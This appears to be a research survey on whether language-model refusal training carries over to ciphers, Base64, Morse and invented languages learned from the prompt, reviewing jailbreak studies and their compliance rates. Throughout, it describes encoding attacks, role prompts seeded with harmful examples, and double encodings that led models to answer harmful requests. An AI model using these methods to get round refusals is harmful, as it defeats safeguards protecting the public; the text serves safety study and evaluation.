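# Whether safety training generalizes to languages and encodings defined only inside the prompt

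## Refusal training and encodings learned from a prompt

Developers train large language models to refuse requests that the developers consider harmful. Most of this training uses ordinary sentences in English and a few other widely spoken languages. Yet the models can also learn a new cipher or a small invented language from a page of explanation and examples in the prompt, and then answer questions in it. If a user has just invented the encoding, no developer can have trained the model to refuse in it, so any refusal must come from training on other kinds of text. Researchers have therefore begun to use made-up encodings to test whether safety training teaches models to respond to what a request means or to how harmful requests usually look.

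### How a model comes to refuse

In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict each next piece of an enormous body of text. To do this, a program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the whole training process of its Olmo models, so they are a convenient example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining (a token is a word or a piece of one), then 100 billion tokens richer in mathematics, code and general knowledge, then a stage on long documents. Some developers cover more languages. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a family of models from a publicly funded academic consortium in Switzerland, gives 15 trillion tokens from 1,811 languages.

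After pretraining alone, a model has no consistent tendency to refuse harmful questions and continues them much as it would any other text. Refusal comes from later training, usually in several steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example conversations, some of which show refusals of harmful requests. In preference training, it is given two answers to the same request and learns to favor the one that people or another AI model marked as better. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or a judging model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

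Examples seem to teach a model how to phrase a refusal, while preference training seems to teach it when to refuse. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) studies Hausa, a West African language. One of its models, trained only on examples, refused 40.5% of harmless prompts. Preference training reduced that to 11.0%, and the model still refused every harmful test prompt.

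Safety makes up only a small part of this training. The Olmo team used 2.27 million examples for its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, and about 89,600 of them, just under 4%, come from safety datasets. Even at ten thousand tokens each, these would equal less than 0.02% of the pretraining text. In the preference stage, 11,881 of the 200,000 prompts are safety prompts. Each preference pair has one answer from a strong model and one from a much weaker model, so the pairs mostly contrast good reasoning with bad, and only incidentally refusal with compliance. The roughly 100,000 prompts for reinforcement learning cover mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no separate safety category. Commercial developers presumably do more safety training, but few publish comparable counts.

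Safety datasets also cover few languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were exclusively English. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, explain why the gap is hard to fill. Native speakers are slow and costly to recruit for such sensitive work, and machine translation misses the local context that makes some requests harmful. Language models often refuse to write the missing data because it is harmful by design. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, audited 21 resources for Hausa, Swahili and French and found no native-language material on self-harm or sexual content in either African language.

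This imbalance underlies the hypothesis of mismatched generalization, which *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes as a contrast between broad abilities and safety training on limited data. But safety training on limited data can still generalize broadly. When Neuwinger and colleagues translated 200 harmful English requests into dozens of languages, Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct's rate of harmful answers rose from zero in English to 13.7% in translation, while the rate for Qwen3.5-27B, another open model, stayed at 0.5% or below in both.

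A little training might also have a large effect because adapting a pretrained model to a task can take little information. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measured this information as the length of the shortest program that, with access to the model's weights, reaches a given score. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes was enough for a strong score. If pretraining has already given a model a concept of harm that spans languages, a few thousand examples might only need to connect refusal to that concept. However, the study tested mathematics, translation and instruction following, so it leaves open whether refusal would take as little information.

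### Learning a rule from the prompt

In-context learning means picking up a task or rule from the prompt without any change to the weights. For example, a user might paste in twenty product reviews labeled "positive" or "negative", followed by an unlabeled one, and the model supplies the missing label. This alone does not show that the model learned anything from the prompt, because it was trained on many reviews and may have just recognized the task.

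Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *ICL CIPHERS*, separated recognizing a task from learning it by replacing a share of the words in the examples in a prompt with unrelated words. In one version the swap was fixed, so every "school" became "apple", and a reader with enough examples could work out the original. In the other, each "school" was replaced with a new random word, so the original could not be recovered. A model that only recognizes the task from the unchanged words should do equally well on both. Given twenty examples, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, labeled 72.3% of the altered Amazon reviews correctly with the fixed swap and 64.7% with the random one. With fifty examples, the scores were 82.6% and 72.5%. On harder tasks the fixed swap's advantage often shrank to a point or two, and in three of sixteen comparisons it vanished or slightly reversed. These models therefore did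 learn part of the rule from the prompt, though at this size not a large part.

The other way to teach an encoding is fine-tuning, meaning further training that changes the weights. In *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small open models and GPT-4.1 mini, and used in-context learning for several commercial models. Fine-tuning may weaken refusal in general, even when the new training text is harmless, so a model that complies afterwards may have lost its earlier tendency to refuse. Researchers who fine-tune must therefore test refusal in plain text again. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged, so any change in refusal comes from what is in the prompt.

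### Four kinds of unfamiliar text

Low-resource languages, such as Hausa, are natural languages with little digital text and few language tools, so there is little data to train models on. Pretraining still exposes a model to some Hausa, in contexts that give the words their meaning, and perhaps even to a few refusals. The amount varies by language. Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rashid* that this makes any comparison hard to interpret, because a researcher cannot easily tell whether a model learned something from the prompt or from earlier training.

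Well-known codes such as Morse are a different case. They appear in pretraining text along with explanations and decoded examples, so a model can recall them much as it recalls a fact. How much this matters is easiest to see with a harmless sentence. Replace every letter with the next one in the alphabet, so that "cat" becomes "dbu":

> The cat sleeps near the warm stove.
>
> Uif dbu tmffqt ofbs uif xbsn tupwf.

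Anyone who moves each letter back one place recovers the ordinary-language version, the plain text, exactly. A rule like this, which changes the written form of a text in a way that a reader can undo, is an encoding. The encoded text keeps the word order, word lengths and repetitions of the original, so "uif" stands for "the" both times. But none of the original words appear in it, so a model can't use what it has learned about the string "cat" to interpret "dbu" until it has applied the rule.

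A one-letter shift, however, is a well-known cipher rather than one made up for a prompt. Books and websites on ciphers often use it as their opening example, which has helped models learn it. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) reports that GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a one-letter shift and 76% with a three-letter shift, which Julius Caesar used, but only 2% with a two-letter shift, which is no harder to compute but is rare in online text. Models have since become much better at rules they could not have memorized. In experiments by Li and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash learned an arbitrary letter substitution from harmless examples in its prompt and then solved 96% of a set of encoded school mathematics problems, compared with 97% in plain text.

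A prompt-defined encoding is one the model learns from explanations or examples in the prompt. Li and colleagues set three conditions for the ones they use. The rule must be reversible. Its output must not resemble ordinary language variation or any conventional cipher, which would exclude the one-letter shift. And the rule must be simple enough that the text is easy to decode, because otherwise a change in refusal might reflect the effort of decoding rather than the unfamiliar look of the text.

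Bafna and colleagues tested something closer to an invented language. They enciphered French letter by letter, named the result Gerestal, and presented it to GPT-5.1 as a new language, with dictionary entries, sample translations and notes on grammar. They did the same with nine other languages. Each addition to the prompt improved the translations into English. Translations into the invented languages were barely better than word-for-word replacement, and the results in both directions were too poor for practical use. The rule was a letter substitution here too, so how well a model handles an encoding depends on the model, the task and the teaching material as well as the type of rule. A model may also understand a request in an encoding but be unable to write a decent answer in it.

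A domain-specific language, or DSL, is a small formal notation with its own vocabulary and grammar, made for one kind of task. SQL, the standard notation for database queries, is an example. A user could define another in a prompt, such as one for watering a garden, in which "bed3 10m dawn" means "water the third bed for ten minutes at sunrise." This line can't be decoded letter by letter into an English sentence, because it includes only what the task needs and the reader fills in the rest from the definitions. A model could understand every line in the notation even though there is no original wording to recover.

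### What can happen to an encoded harmful request

Researchers sum up most refusal tests in one figure, the harmful-compliance rate: the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer. Many papers call it attack success rate, or ASR. Lin, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Against The Achilles' Heel*, write it as

ASR = Σ I(Qᵢ) / |D|

where D is the set of test requests, |D| is their number, and I(Qᵢ) equals 1 if the model complied with request Qᵢ and 0 if it did not. The trouble lies in deciding when I equals 1. Some studies look for stock phrases such as "I am sorry" and count every answer without one as compliance. Others ask a second language model to judge. With encodings the phrase method breaks down, because a refusal in cipher contains no English apology, and neither does gibberish. Li and colleagues convert encoded answers back to plain text before an automatic judge scores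 them. When a person checked 100 of the judge's verdicts on GPT-4.1 mini, 96 were right.

Quite different events can produce the same rate. Li and colleagues' experiments include all the main kinds of event, though they use only one type of letter substitution.

A model may fail to comply with an encoded harmful request because it cannot read it. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 mini correctly answered between 79% and 91% of the plain-text questions on three standard benchmarks, but none of the encoded ones. It also complied with none of the encoded harmful requests.

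A model may understand an encoded request and still refuse it. Claude 4 Sonnet learned the encoding from its prompt well enough to answer most encoded science and mathematics questions. It answered 79% of the encoded harmful requests with a refusal written in the same encoding and complied with 12%.

A model may understand the encoded request and comply. Gemini 3 Flash gave harmful answers to 2.3% of the requests in plain text and 43.0% in the encoding. The encoding does not account for all of that rise, because the prompts in this test included some harmful examples. When every example was harmless, Gemini's rate rose from 1% to 11%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's from 0% to 28%.

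Finally, a model may decline to use the encoding at all. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 returned empty messages to the encoded prompts, probably because of a filter on the provider's side, and Li and colleagues left both out of their results. They put GPT-5.3 Instant in the same group. It complied with 1% of the harmful requests, and 70% of its answers were refusals in ordinary English, which they interpret as declining to use the encoding. That is plausible, but GPT-5.3 Instant did produce new content in the encoding at other times, so it may sometimes have decoded a request, recognized the harm and refused in its usual style.

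Transfer means that training on one kind of text changes behavior on another. Only cases in which a model reads the request and then refuses or complies are evidence about transfer. A model that cannot read the requests would comply with 0% of the harmful ones even without safety training, and it would also fail to answer a request for a soup recipe. A model that refuses everything in an unfamiliar encoding would refuse the soup recipe too. Refusing everything can be a sound way to protect the public, but it shows only that the model is cautious about encodings, not how it would respond to a request it engaged with.

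A harmful-compliance rate in an encoding means little without a measure of how well the model does harmless tasks in the same encoding. That measure needs care too, because a model can partly understand an encoding. Li and colleagues scattered extra letters through encoded text until a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B scored 1% or less on their three benchmarks. The model still carried out 28% of harmless open-ended instructions coherently, because it could follow the gist of the text without the detail that a mathematics problem requires.

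### Three accounts of what safety training stores

If a model understands an encoded request, whether it refuses depends on what its safety training linked refusal to. There are three main accounts of what that is.

On the form-bound account, safety training ties refusal to the wordings and formats in the training data. This is consistent with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues trace to a 2023 paper. Under that hypothesis, models acquire nearly all their knowledge in pretraining, and later training only teaches them which formats to use with people. A common kind of mistaken refusal also supports the form-bound account. Lin and colleagues describe models that refuse to explain how to "kill" a Python process, which just means stopping a program, as if the word itself were dangerous.

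On the meaning-bound account, refusal depends on what a request means, in whatever form the model can understand. Models can translate, so they clearly handle meaning across different forms, and refusal might be tied to that meaning.

The weak-signal account lies between these views. On this account, refusal depends on one harm signal that all forms of text share, but unfamiliar forms produce it late or weakly, sometimes too weakly to trigger a refusal. Li and colleagues explain their results in roughly this way.

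The accounts predict different behavior. If refusal follows meaning, it should improve with competence, and a model that works as well in an encoding as in plain text should refuse about as often there. Failures to refuse should occur mostly where the model misunderstands the request. If refusal is tied to form, the model should refuse less often in the encoding than in plain text as soon as it can read the encoding, and this gap should persist however fluent it becomes. If the signal is weak, the model should refuse blatantly harmful requests but comply with less obvious ones, and it should fail less often as the encoding grows familiar. Refusal may return when the model first writes out the plain text, but this would not distinguish the form-bound account from the weak-signal account. Both predict it, because the written-out request is in a familiar form again.

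Researchers cannot tell a missing signal from a very faint one by behavior alone, so some look inside the model. They record its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while it processes a text, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to test whether the activations carry some piece of information. They also look for a refusal direction, a direction in activation space along which harmful and harmless requests differ and which controls refusal. If the meaning-bound account is right, a probe that learned to detect harm from plain text should work nearly as well on encoded text, and encoded harmful requests should lie about as far along the refusal direction as plain ones. If the weak-signal account is right, the probe should still work, but less accurately or only in later layers, and artificially strengthening the signal should restore refusal. If the form-bound account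 is right, the probe could succeed or fail, because a model might represent the harm without connecting it to refusal, but encoded harmful requests should lie almost no distance along the refusal direction.

Further safety training should also have different effects under each account. If refusal is meaning-bound, more refusal examples in plain English should help in every encoding the model can read, and so should anything that improves its reading. If refusal is form-bound, more English examples should do almost nothing for an encoding, and examples in one encoding should help almost only in that encoding. If the signal is weak, training that amplifies it should also help in encodings the model never trained on, though it might make the model refuse more harmless requests. Training a model to refuse in one encoding and testing it only in that encoding therefore does little to distinguish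 the accounts, because refusal could return there under any of them.

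## How the ability to read an encoding affects refusal

An encoding can test refusal only in models that can read it. In 2023 the best commercial models could read several well-known encodings but could not learn a new letter cipher from a prompt, though some models could a year later. As models learned to read more encodings, they also complied with more harmful requests. Researchers have suggested that this may happen because encoded text differs too much from safety training text for refusal to carry over, or because decoding takes up computation that the model needs to recognize harm.

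### Well-known encodings in 2023

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) sent 32 harmful requests to three leading commercial models of the time, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. They sorted the responses by hand into refusals, on-topic answers, and unclear cases, where the model misunderstood the request or strayed from it. The encodings they tested included Base64, a standard way to represent data as text, and a cipher that shifts each letter thirteen places in the alphabet.

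| Model | Form of the request | Complied | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Plain text | 3% | 97% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Base64 | 3% | 6% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | Plain text | 3% | 94% | 3% |
| GPT-4 | Base64 | 34% | 66% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | Thirteen-letter shift | 16% | 22% | 62% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 3% of the harmful requests in plain text and 3% in Base64. It refused nearly all the plain-text requests but failed to understand nearly all the Base64 ones, and it could not carry out a harmless request in Base64 either. GPT-4 could read Base64 and complied with about a third of the Base64 requests.

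GPT-4 could barely read the thirteen-letter shift. It complied with 16% of the shifted requests, compared with 34% in Base64. The lower rate doesn't show that GPT-4 was safer with the shift, because it gave a clear response to only 12 of the 32 requests. It complied with 5 of those 12 (42%), so when it responded clearly, it was no more likely to refuse than in Base64.

When GPT-4 had to both read and answer in Base64, as in the condition shown above, it refused two-thirds of requests and answered a third. Wei and colleagues thought it unlikely that safety training included anything as unnatural as Base64. If they were right, those refusals must have carried over from training on ordinary text. When only the request was in Base64, GPT-4 refused 88% and complied with 9%, close to its behavior in plain text, so reading an encoded request did not by itself make it much less likely to refuse.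 Wei and colleagues suggest that the opening of a model's own answer helps steer it toward or away from refusal, and that an encoded opening does this less well.

### How much of the effect comes from the encoding

In *GPT-4 Is Too Smart to Be Safe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023) tested separately whether models could converse in each encoding. People judged 50 answers per encoding and counted an answer as valid if it was natural and relevant. In a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter three places, none of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers were valid, compared with 94% of GPT-4's. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 73.4% of 199 requests about crime in that cipher, and to none in plain text.

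However, besides teaching the cipher, the prompts gave the model a role as a cipher expert and showed it examples of harmful answers. As a control, Yuan and colleagues kept a similar role and the harmful examples but wrote everything in ordinary English. GPT-4 still gave harmful answers to 70.9% of the requests, compared with 73.4% with the cipher. With the harmful examples but no role, the rate was 1.0%. The encoding alone therefore cannot explain the 73.4% rate.

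Yuan and colleagues took the control as a sign that models have a "secret cipher" of their own. A simpler explanation is that mentioning ciphers made GPT-4 less likely to refuse. When the role referred to English instead of a cipher, the rate of unsafe responses fell from 70.9% to 1.0%. Any study that explains an encoding in the prompt therefore needs a control that gives the same explanation but makes the request in plain text.

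Replacing the harmful examples with harmless ones gives a better estimate of the encoding's own effect. The last two columns show GPT-4's harmful-compliance rate with each kind of example.

| Form of the conversation | Valid answers | Harmful examples | Harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesar cipher | 94% | 73.4% | 25.6% |
| Morse code | 86% | 55.3% | 39.7% |
| Numerical character codes (ASCII) | 100% | 68.3% | 2.0% |
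| Ordinary English, with the role | 96% | 70.9% | 1.0% |

With harmless examples, the role had almost no effect in ordinary English, but GPT-4 still gave harmful answers to about a quarter of the requests in the Caesar cipher, so some of the effect seems to come from the encoding. The effect varied among the encodings GPT-4 could read. GPT-4 complied least in character codes, which it handled best, and most in Morse code, which it handled worst. This order is the opposite of what one would expect if better reading simply led to more compliance, though three encodings are too few to establish a trend.

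Claude 2, another model of the time, gave valid answers in character codes 96% of the time but never gave harmful ones, even when the prompt included harmful examples. Being able to read an encoding was therefore not enough to make a model comply with harmful requests written in it.

Yuan and colleagues also tried their own cipher, a random substitution of letters, but it failed even with more than ten examples in the prompt. So a letter cipher defined only in the prompt could not be used to test refusal in the models of 2023.

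### Encodings generated at random

In *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, Huang, Li and Tang (2024) used explanations and examples in the prompt to teach randomly generated encodings to models from the Claude 3, Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o families. Because they generated the encodings themselves, they could gradually increase the difficulty and observe how refusal changed. They also counted incoherent answers and unhelpful ones, such as answers that only repeated the question.

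The smaller models mostly refused requests in the easiest encodings. As the encodings became harder, refusals fell toward zero and harmful compliance rose to a peak. With even harder encodings, harmful compliance also fell to zero, because the models' answers turned into repetition and nonsense.

Huang and colleagues measured competence in the same kinds of encoding with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Accuracy fell steadily as the encodings got harder, so the models were already doing worse on harmless questions when compliance peaked. Within a model family, the more capable model had a higher compliance peak and was more accurate at that peak.

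The peak rates are hard to compare with those of other studies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate reached 86.3% on one set of requests, but Huang and colleagues counted a request as answered if any of several attempts succeeded, each with a new random encoding. Allowing repeated attempts more than doubled the rate. But their judging was strict, because people checked every answer that an automatic judge had marked as harmful and kept only those with specific, correct and practical content.

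### Decoding and refusal side by side

*When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability* (Handa, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports how often a model correctly decoded 50 harmful requests and how often it complied with them. GPT-4o decoded all the requests in Base64 and complied with 10%. With one of the paper's new ciphers, which replaced some words with unrelated ones and supplied a key, it decoded 98% and complied with 40%. Every request also came with a sentence encouraging a full answer, but GPT-4o still complied with none of the requests in plain text.

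Handa and colleagues conclude that developers have added common encodings such as Base64 to safety training, because compliance in them was lower than in earlier reports. They may be right, but the comparison with Wei and colleagues is weak evidence. GPT-4's 34% compliance rate came from prompts that encoded both the request and the answer. Prompts with only the request in Base64 seem closer to Handa and colleagues' design, and on those GPT-4's rate was 9%, nearly the same as GPT-4o's 10%.

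The same control gave different results for two open models. In plain text with the encouraging sentence, Llama 3.1 70B complied with 48% of the requests and Llama 3.1 8B with 66%. The word cipher raised these rates to 54% and 88%. The 88% was the highest rate for any of the new ciphers, but most of it was not due to the encoding.

Some models complied with requests they had apparently failed to decode. Gemini 1.5 Flash decoded only 8% of the requests in which each word was spelled backward, yet it complied with 66%. Handa and colleagues examined some of the responses and found that models often recovered part of a sentence and inferred the rest. Exact decoding therefore underestimates how much a model can read, as a mathematics test did for the Llama model that could follow the gist of encoded instructions. The models also use their knowledge of English to decode. On a separate set of harmless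 sentences, their success rate fell by almost 23 percentage points on average when random characters replaced the English. That set was small, and *CipherBank* (2025) criticizes it for relying on 40 selected texts and telling the model how they were encoded.

Handa and colleagues also rewrote the harmful requests to keep the alarming words but ask for something harmless, such as how to neutralize a poison. Of the five encodings in this test, GPT-4o wrongly refused these requests most often in the two it decoded most successfully. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrongly refused up to 16% of them. So the models did sometimes refuse in response to encoded words, but they reacted partly to the words themselves rather than to the purpose of the request.

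When Handa and colleagues applied two encodings in succession, GPT-4o still decoded 92% of the requests in the most successful combination, and its compliance rose from 40% to 78%. The other three models could decode almost none of the doubly encoded requests, and their highest compliance rates fell. In a later version of the study, Handa and colleagues report a smaller rise in compliance for gpt-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, from 60% with one encoding to 72% with several.

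Many models still have trouble with encodings. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) covers five open models and 10,500 responses, and scores safe handling separately from failure to understand. Harmful compliance fell almost to zero when requests were encoded or had letters replaced with similar-looking digits and symbols, but failures to understand rose sharply. Added emoji and invisible characters left the text mostly readable, and their effect on compliance varied by model. By contrast, Rivasseau (2026) reports in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* that newer, more capable models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI can learn ciphers through prompting alone, and that safety measures can fail in those ciphers.

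### Two explanations for the loss of refusal

Wei and colleagues proposed mismatched generalization to explain results like GPT-4's in Base64. The argument has three premises:

1. A model's abilities cover more kinds of text than its safety training does.
2. The model can therefore follow instructions in some kinds of text in which it never saw a refusal during training.
3. Refusal learned in ordinary text carries over weakly, or not at all, to text that looks very different.

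If all three claims hold, the model will answer harmful requests in unfamiliar text that it would refuse in plain text. The claim about coverage has good support, because safety data is mostly in English. The claim that refusal carries over weakly is less certain. GPT-4 refused two-thirds of the Base64 requests, so refusal can carry over at least in part.

Wei and colleagues noted that GPT-4 could not reliably follow instructions written in the thirteen-letter shift, but that a later model might. If, as they hypothesized, abilities generalize to new kinds of text faster than refusal does, each more capable model will have new gaps in its refusals. They therefore argued that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

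Huang and colleagues favor a different explanation, the overload hypothesis. Its premises are these:

1. A model has a limited amount of computation available while it reads and answers a request.
2. In an encoded conversation, it has to translate, compose an answer and recognize harm with that same computation.
3. A harder encoding takes up more of it for translation.
4. Recognizing harm suffers sooner than composing an answer does.

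Huang and colleagues do not state the last premise, but the hypothesis depends on it. If both abilities declined together, a model that could no longer recognize a harmful request could not write a useful answer to it either. The premise is plausible for a model that judges harm quickly at the start and then has many words in which to work out an answer, but it requires separate evidence.

The two hypotheses also differ in how well they apply to encodings defined only in the prompt. Huang and colleagues define mismatched generalization as involving text that resembles pretraining data but not safety data. A random cipher resembles neither, so their definition does not cover it. Wei and colleagues' argument can be extended to such a cipher if the relevant ability is learning from the prompt in general. In that case, pretraining teaches the model to pick up new encodings, but safety training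 does not teach it to refuse in them as broadly.

Mismatched generalization fits the form-bound account of what safety training stores if nothing carries over to the encoding, and the weak-signal account if something does. Overload is closer to the weak-signal account, because the model has a harm signal that could work in the encoding but lacks the computation to produce it strongly or soon enough.

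### Separating the two hypotheses

Huang and colleagues' curves do not distinguish between the hypotheses, because their harder encodings changed more of the letters, which made the text both harder to decode and less like English. Overload predicts that refusals will fall as decoding gets harder, and mismatched generalization predicts that they will fall as the text becomes less like English.

A better test would use an encoding that is new to the model but so easy that using it barely reduces the model's competence. If overload is the main cause, the model should refuse about as often in this encoding as in plain text, because it would still have enough computation available. It should refuse less often, even though the encoding is easy, if mismatched generalization is the main cause. Researchers would have to measure competence on harmless tasks, since a model can decode a sentence correctly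 and still have little capacity left for anything else. Because of Yuan and colleagues' results, they would also need a control with the same explanations and examples but a plain-text request.

The reverse test keeps the harmful request in ordinary English and adds a demanding but harmless task for the model to do at the same time. The overload explanation predicts fewer refusals in this test too, but mismatched generalization does not, as long as the combination of tasks is familiar to the model.

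GPT-4o's results with the word cipher come fairly close to the first test. The model decoded 98% of the requests, so the cipher was easy, yet it complied with 40%, compared with none in plain text. Overload alone can't easily explain that. But Handa and colleagues measured no skill in the cipher other than decoding, and the key in the prompt listed the original words in ordinary English. GPT-4o may have failed to refuse because the words of the request were scattered, rather than because their form was unfamiliar.

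The results for the Gemini models in Huang and colleagues' study also fit the overload hypothesis poorly. The models' harmful compliance kept rising as the encodings became easier, and refusals never took over again. If overload had suppressed the refusals, easier encodings should have brought them back.

Huang and colleagues also tried using a second copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a filter, which only had to read the conversation and classify it. The filter lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's harmful-compliance rate by 10 percentage points, from 73.8%, and blocked no harmless requests. If the main problem were having to translate, answer and recognize harm all at once, a copy with no answer to write should have caught many more harmful answers, though Huang and colleagues do not discuss this. Overload could still explain the result if reading the encoding was demanding enough on its own. A filter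 built on the weaker Claude 3 Haiku stopped nearly all harmful answers, but it also blocked 96% of the harmless requests, so it was mostly reacting to the encoding.

The results with two encodings in succession are consistent with either explanation. GPT-4o's compliance nearly doubled while its decoding rate fell by only a few points. The extra layer may have taken up computation without causing many errors, or it may have made the text even less familiar. Li and colleagues' results for Gemini 3 Flash are closer to a clean test, since the model's compliance rose, even with harmless examples, in a cipher that barely affected its performance in mathematics. This evidence suggests that overload is not the whole explanation, though it may well add to the loss of refusal in harder encodings. The evidence also counts against the strongest form of mismatched generalization, because models often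 refuse in encodings they can read.

### Languages learned from a grammar

All these encodings are rules for rewriting an existing English or Chinese sentence. A new language with its own words and grammar would be a harder test, because a model could not recover the English by replacing letters or words one at a time. Translation research suggests that models can partly learn such a language from a prompt.

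The best-known example is Kalamang, a language with almost no presence on the web. In the benchmark Machine Translation from One Book, a model translates between Kalamang and English using a grammar book, a word list and 375 pairs of translated sentences (*Cartridges*, 2025). The grammar book is about 500 pages long and also contains more than a thousand translated examples, so a model could learn from the explanations or just imitate the examples.

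*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) measures the effects of explanations and examples separately. It scores translations with chrF++, a scale from 0 to 100 based on how many strings of letters and words a translation shares with a human one. Adding the explanations to the examples raised scores by only 0.7 points for translation into Kalamang and lowered them by 0.3 for translation into English. Removing the examples lowered scores by up to 8 points. The models tested therefore learned mostly from examples, much as they learn a cipher.

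Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025), in *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, tested whether a model can learn from explanations of a language's grammar. They enciphered French and Latin to make languages the model could not have seen, and wrote a grammar and dictionary for them. To translate "the corals", for example, the model had to look up the noun and apply a rule for an irregular plural. Each of the 1,400 basic test items used a different cipher key, so learning the vocabulary of one item did not help with another. The model learned from the explanations, but less so as the grammar became more complex. Fine-tuning on worked examples of reasoning helped considerably, but the benefit did not extend well to unfamiliar or more complex grammar.

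A word list helps most when the vocabulary is entirely new. *ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 21 existing invented languages, such as Esperanto and Klingon. Adding dictionary entries to the prompt raised the scores of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, by an average of 9.8 points for languages with made-up vocabularies and 5.1 points for those that borrow from natural languages. In most of the languages, models understood text better than they wrote it, which would complicate a refusal test.

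Developers can also train the general skill of using a grammar and dictionary. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, gave small models such material in the prompt and rewarded good translations. On Kalamang, which was held out of training, Qwen3-4B's score for translation from English rose from 0.26 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across five languages it had not trained on, its average score was 0.27 after this training, compared with 0.09 after fine-tuning on correct translations. Because the reward depended only on translation quality, training of this kind could extend a model's reading ability to languages that nobody has yet described to it, without giving it any examples of refusal in them. Mismatched generalization assumes this imbalance between ability and safety training.

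None of these studies gave the models harmful requests, and there appears to be no published test of refusal in a language that a model learned from a grammar and word list in its prompt. One obstacle is that models translate such languages poorly. Even the improved Kalamang scores are low, and Bafna and colleagues had the same problem with GPT-5.1. If a model gave a harmful answer in one of these languages, it might have mistranslated the request as something innocent. A useful test would first need a language, or a simple enough part of one, in which the model reliably carries out harmless requests.

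## Competence and refusal measured in the same encoding

Letter ciphers are better than invented languages for comparing competence and refusal, because recent models can learn a cipher from a prompt and still do most harmless tasks well. Li and colleagues gave models harmless and harmful requests in the same cipher and measured how both changed from plain text. Most of the models kept nearly all their competence but gave many more harmful answers. The size of the increase depended heavily on whether the models had seen harmful examples while learning the cipher.

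### Four measurements

Li and colleagues measured four rates for each model:

- Uₒ, its competence in plain text
- Uₜ, its competence in the encoding
- Aₒ, its harmful-compliance rate in plain text
- Aₜ, its harmful-compliance rate in the encoding

They then compared the loss of competence, Uₒ − Uₜ, with the rise in harmful compliance, Aₜ − Aₒ. If refusal carried over to the encoding as well as competence did, both differences would be small.

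Many attack studies report only Aₜ, which can't show by itself that refusal failed to carry over. After fine-tuning on the cipher, Mistral 7B complied with 78.0% of the encoded harmful requests, but the same model complied with 80.3% in plain text, so it had little refusal to carry over. A low Aₜ is little evidence of refusal unless the model can read the requests. If competence collapses along with refusal, the encoding may have disrupted everything the model does. The informative cases are models that refuse reliably in plain text and work well in the encoding.

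Li and colleagues measured competence with MMLU, the school science questions of ARC-Challenge and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, and took harmful requests from AdvBench. Each test had 100 items. They counted an answer as harmful only if two judging models both rated its harmfulness at least three out of five. Huang and colleagues counted a success if any of several random ciphers worked. Li and colleagues instead chose one cipher in advance and used it throughout, so a search for the most effective encoding did not inflate their rates.

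### Learning the cipher from a prompt

In the experiments without fine-tuning, which date from April 2026, every test question followed the same block of examples, all written in the cipher. In the main version, harmful requests with harmful answers made up a tenth of this block. In a second version, every example was harmless.

| Measure | Gemini 3 Flash, plain text | Gemini 3 Flash, encoded | Claude 4 Sonnet, plain text | Claude 4 Sonnet, encoded |
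|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, harmless examples | 89% | 83% | 90% | 59% |
| ARC-Challenge, harmless examples | 97% | 99% | 98% | 93% |
| GSM8K, harmless examples | 97% | 96% | 95% | 90% |
| Harmful compliance, harmless examples | 1% | 11% | 0% | 28% |
| Harmful compliance, some harmful examples | 2.3% | 43.0% | 0.0% | 12.0% |

Gemini worked almost as well in the cipher as in plain text. In the main version, its accuracy differed by 7.3 points on MMLU, 0.0 on ARC-Challenge and 2.0 on GSM8K. Only about a fifth of the words in its decoded answers also appeared in the questions, so it was not just copying encoded words. Yet its harmful-compliance rate rose by more than 40 points.

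Even so, Gemini refused 42% of the harmful requests and complied with 50% in one run of the main version that Li and colleagues sorted. It wrote every refusal in the cipher. It refused these requests even though the examples in its prompt showed harmful requests being answered. If refusal depended only on the form of a request, Gemini should not have refused in a cipher it had just learned.

Claude's competence is harder to judge. Its accuracy on MMLU fell by 31 points with harmless examples, and Li and colleagues attribute this drop mostly to caution. In the cipher, Claude often withheld answers to multiple-choice questions or asked for clarification. The smaller losses on the other two tests support this explanation, but Claude may also have misunderstood some questions.

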